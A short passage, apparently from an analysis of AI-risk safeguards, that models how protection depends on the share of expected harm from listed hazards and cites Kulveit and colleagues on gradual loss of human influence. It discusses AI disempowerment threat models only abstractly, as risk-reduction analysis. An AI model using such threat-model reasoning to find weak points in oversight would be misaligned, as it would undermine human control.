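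The largest uncertainty is how much of the expected harm comes from listed hazards. In the first model, a hazard has a 0.8 chance of being listed, but the unlisted ones could be worse than average. If listed hazards account for only 40% of the expected harm, protection falls to under 10%, and listing becomes the weakest step. Raising that 40% by ten points would then add 2.4 points of protection, while a ten-point improvement in the response would add 1.9. Someone who expects the main danger to be the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe should therefore treat the failure to list hazards as the most damaging.
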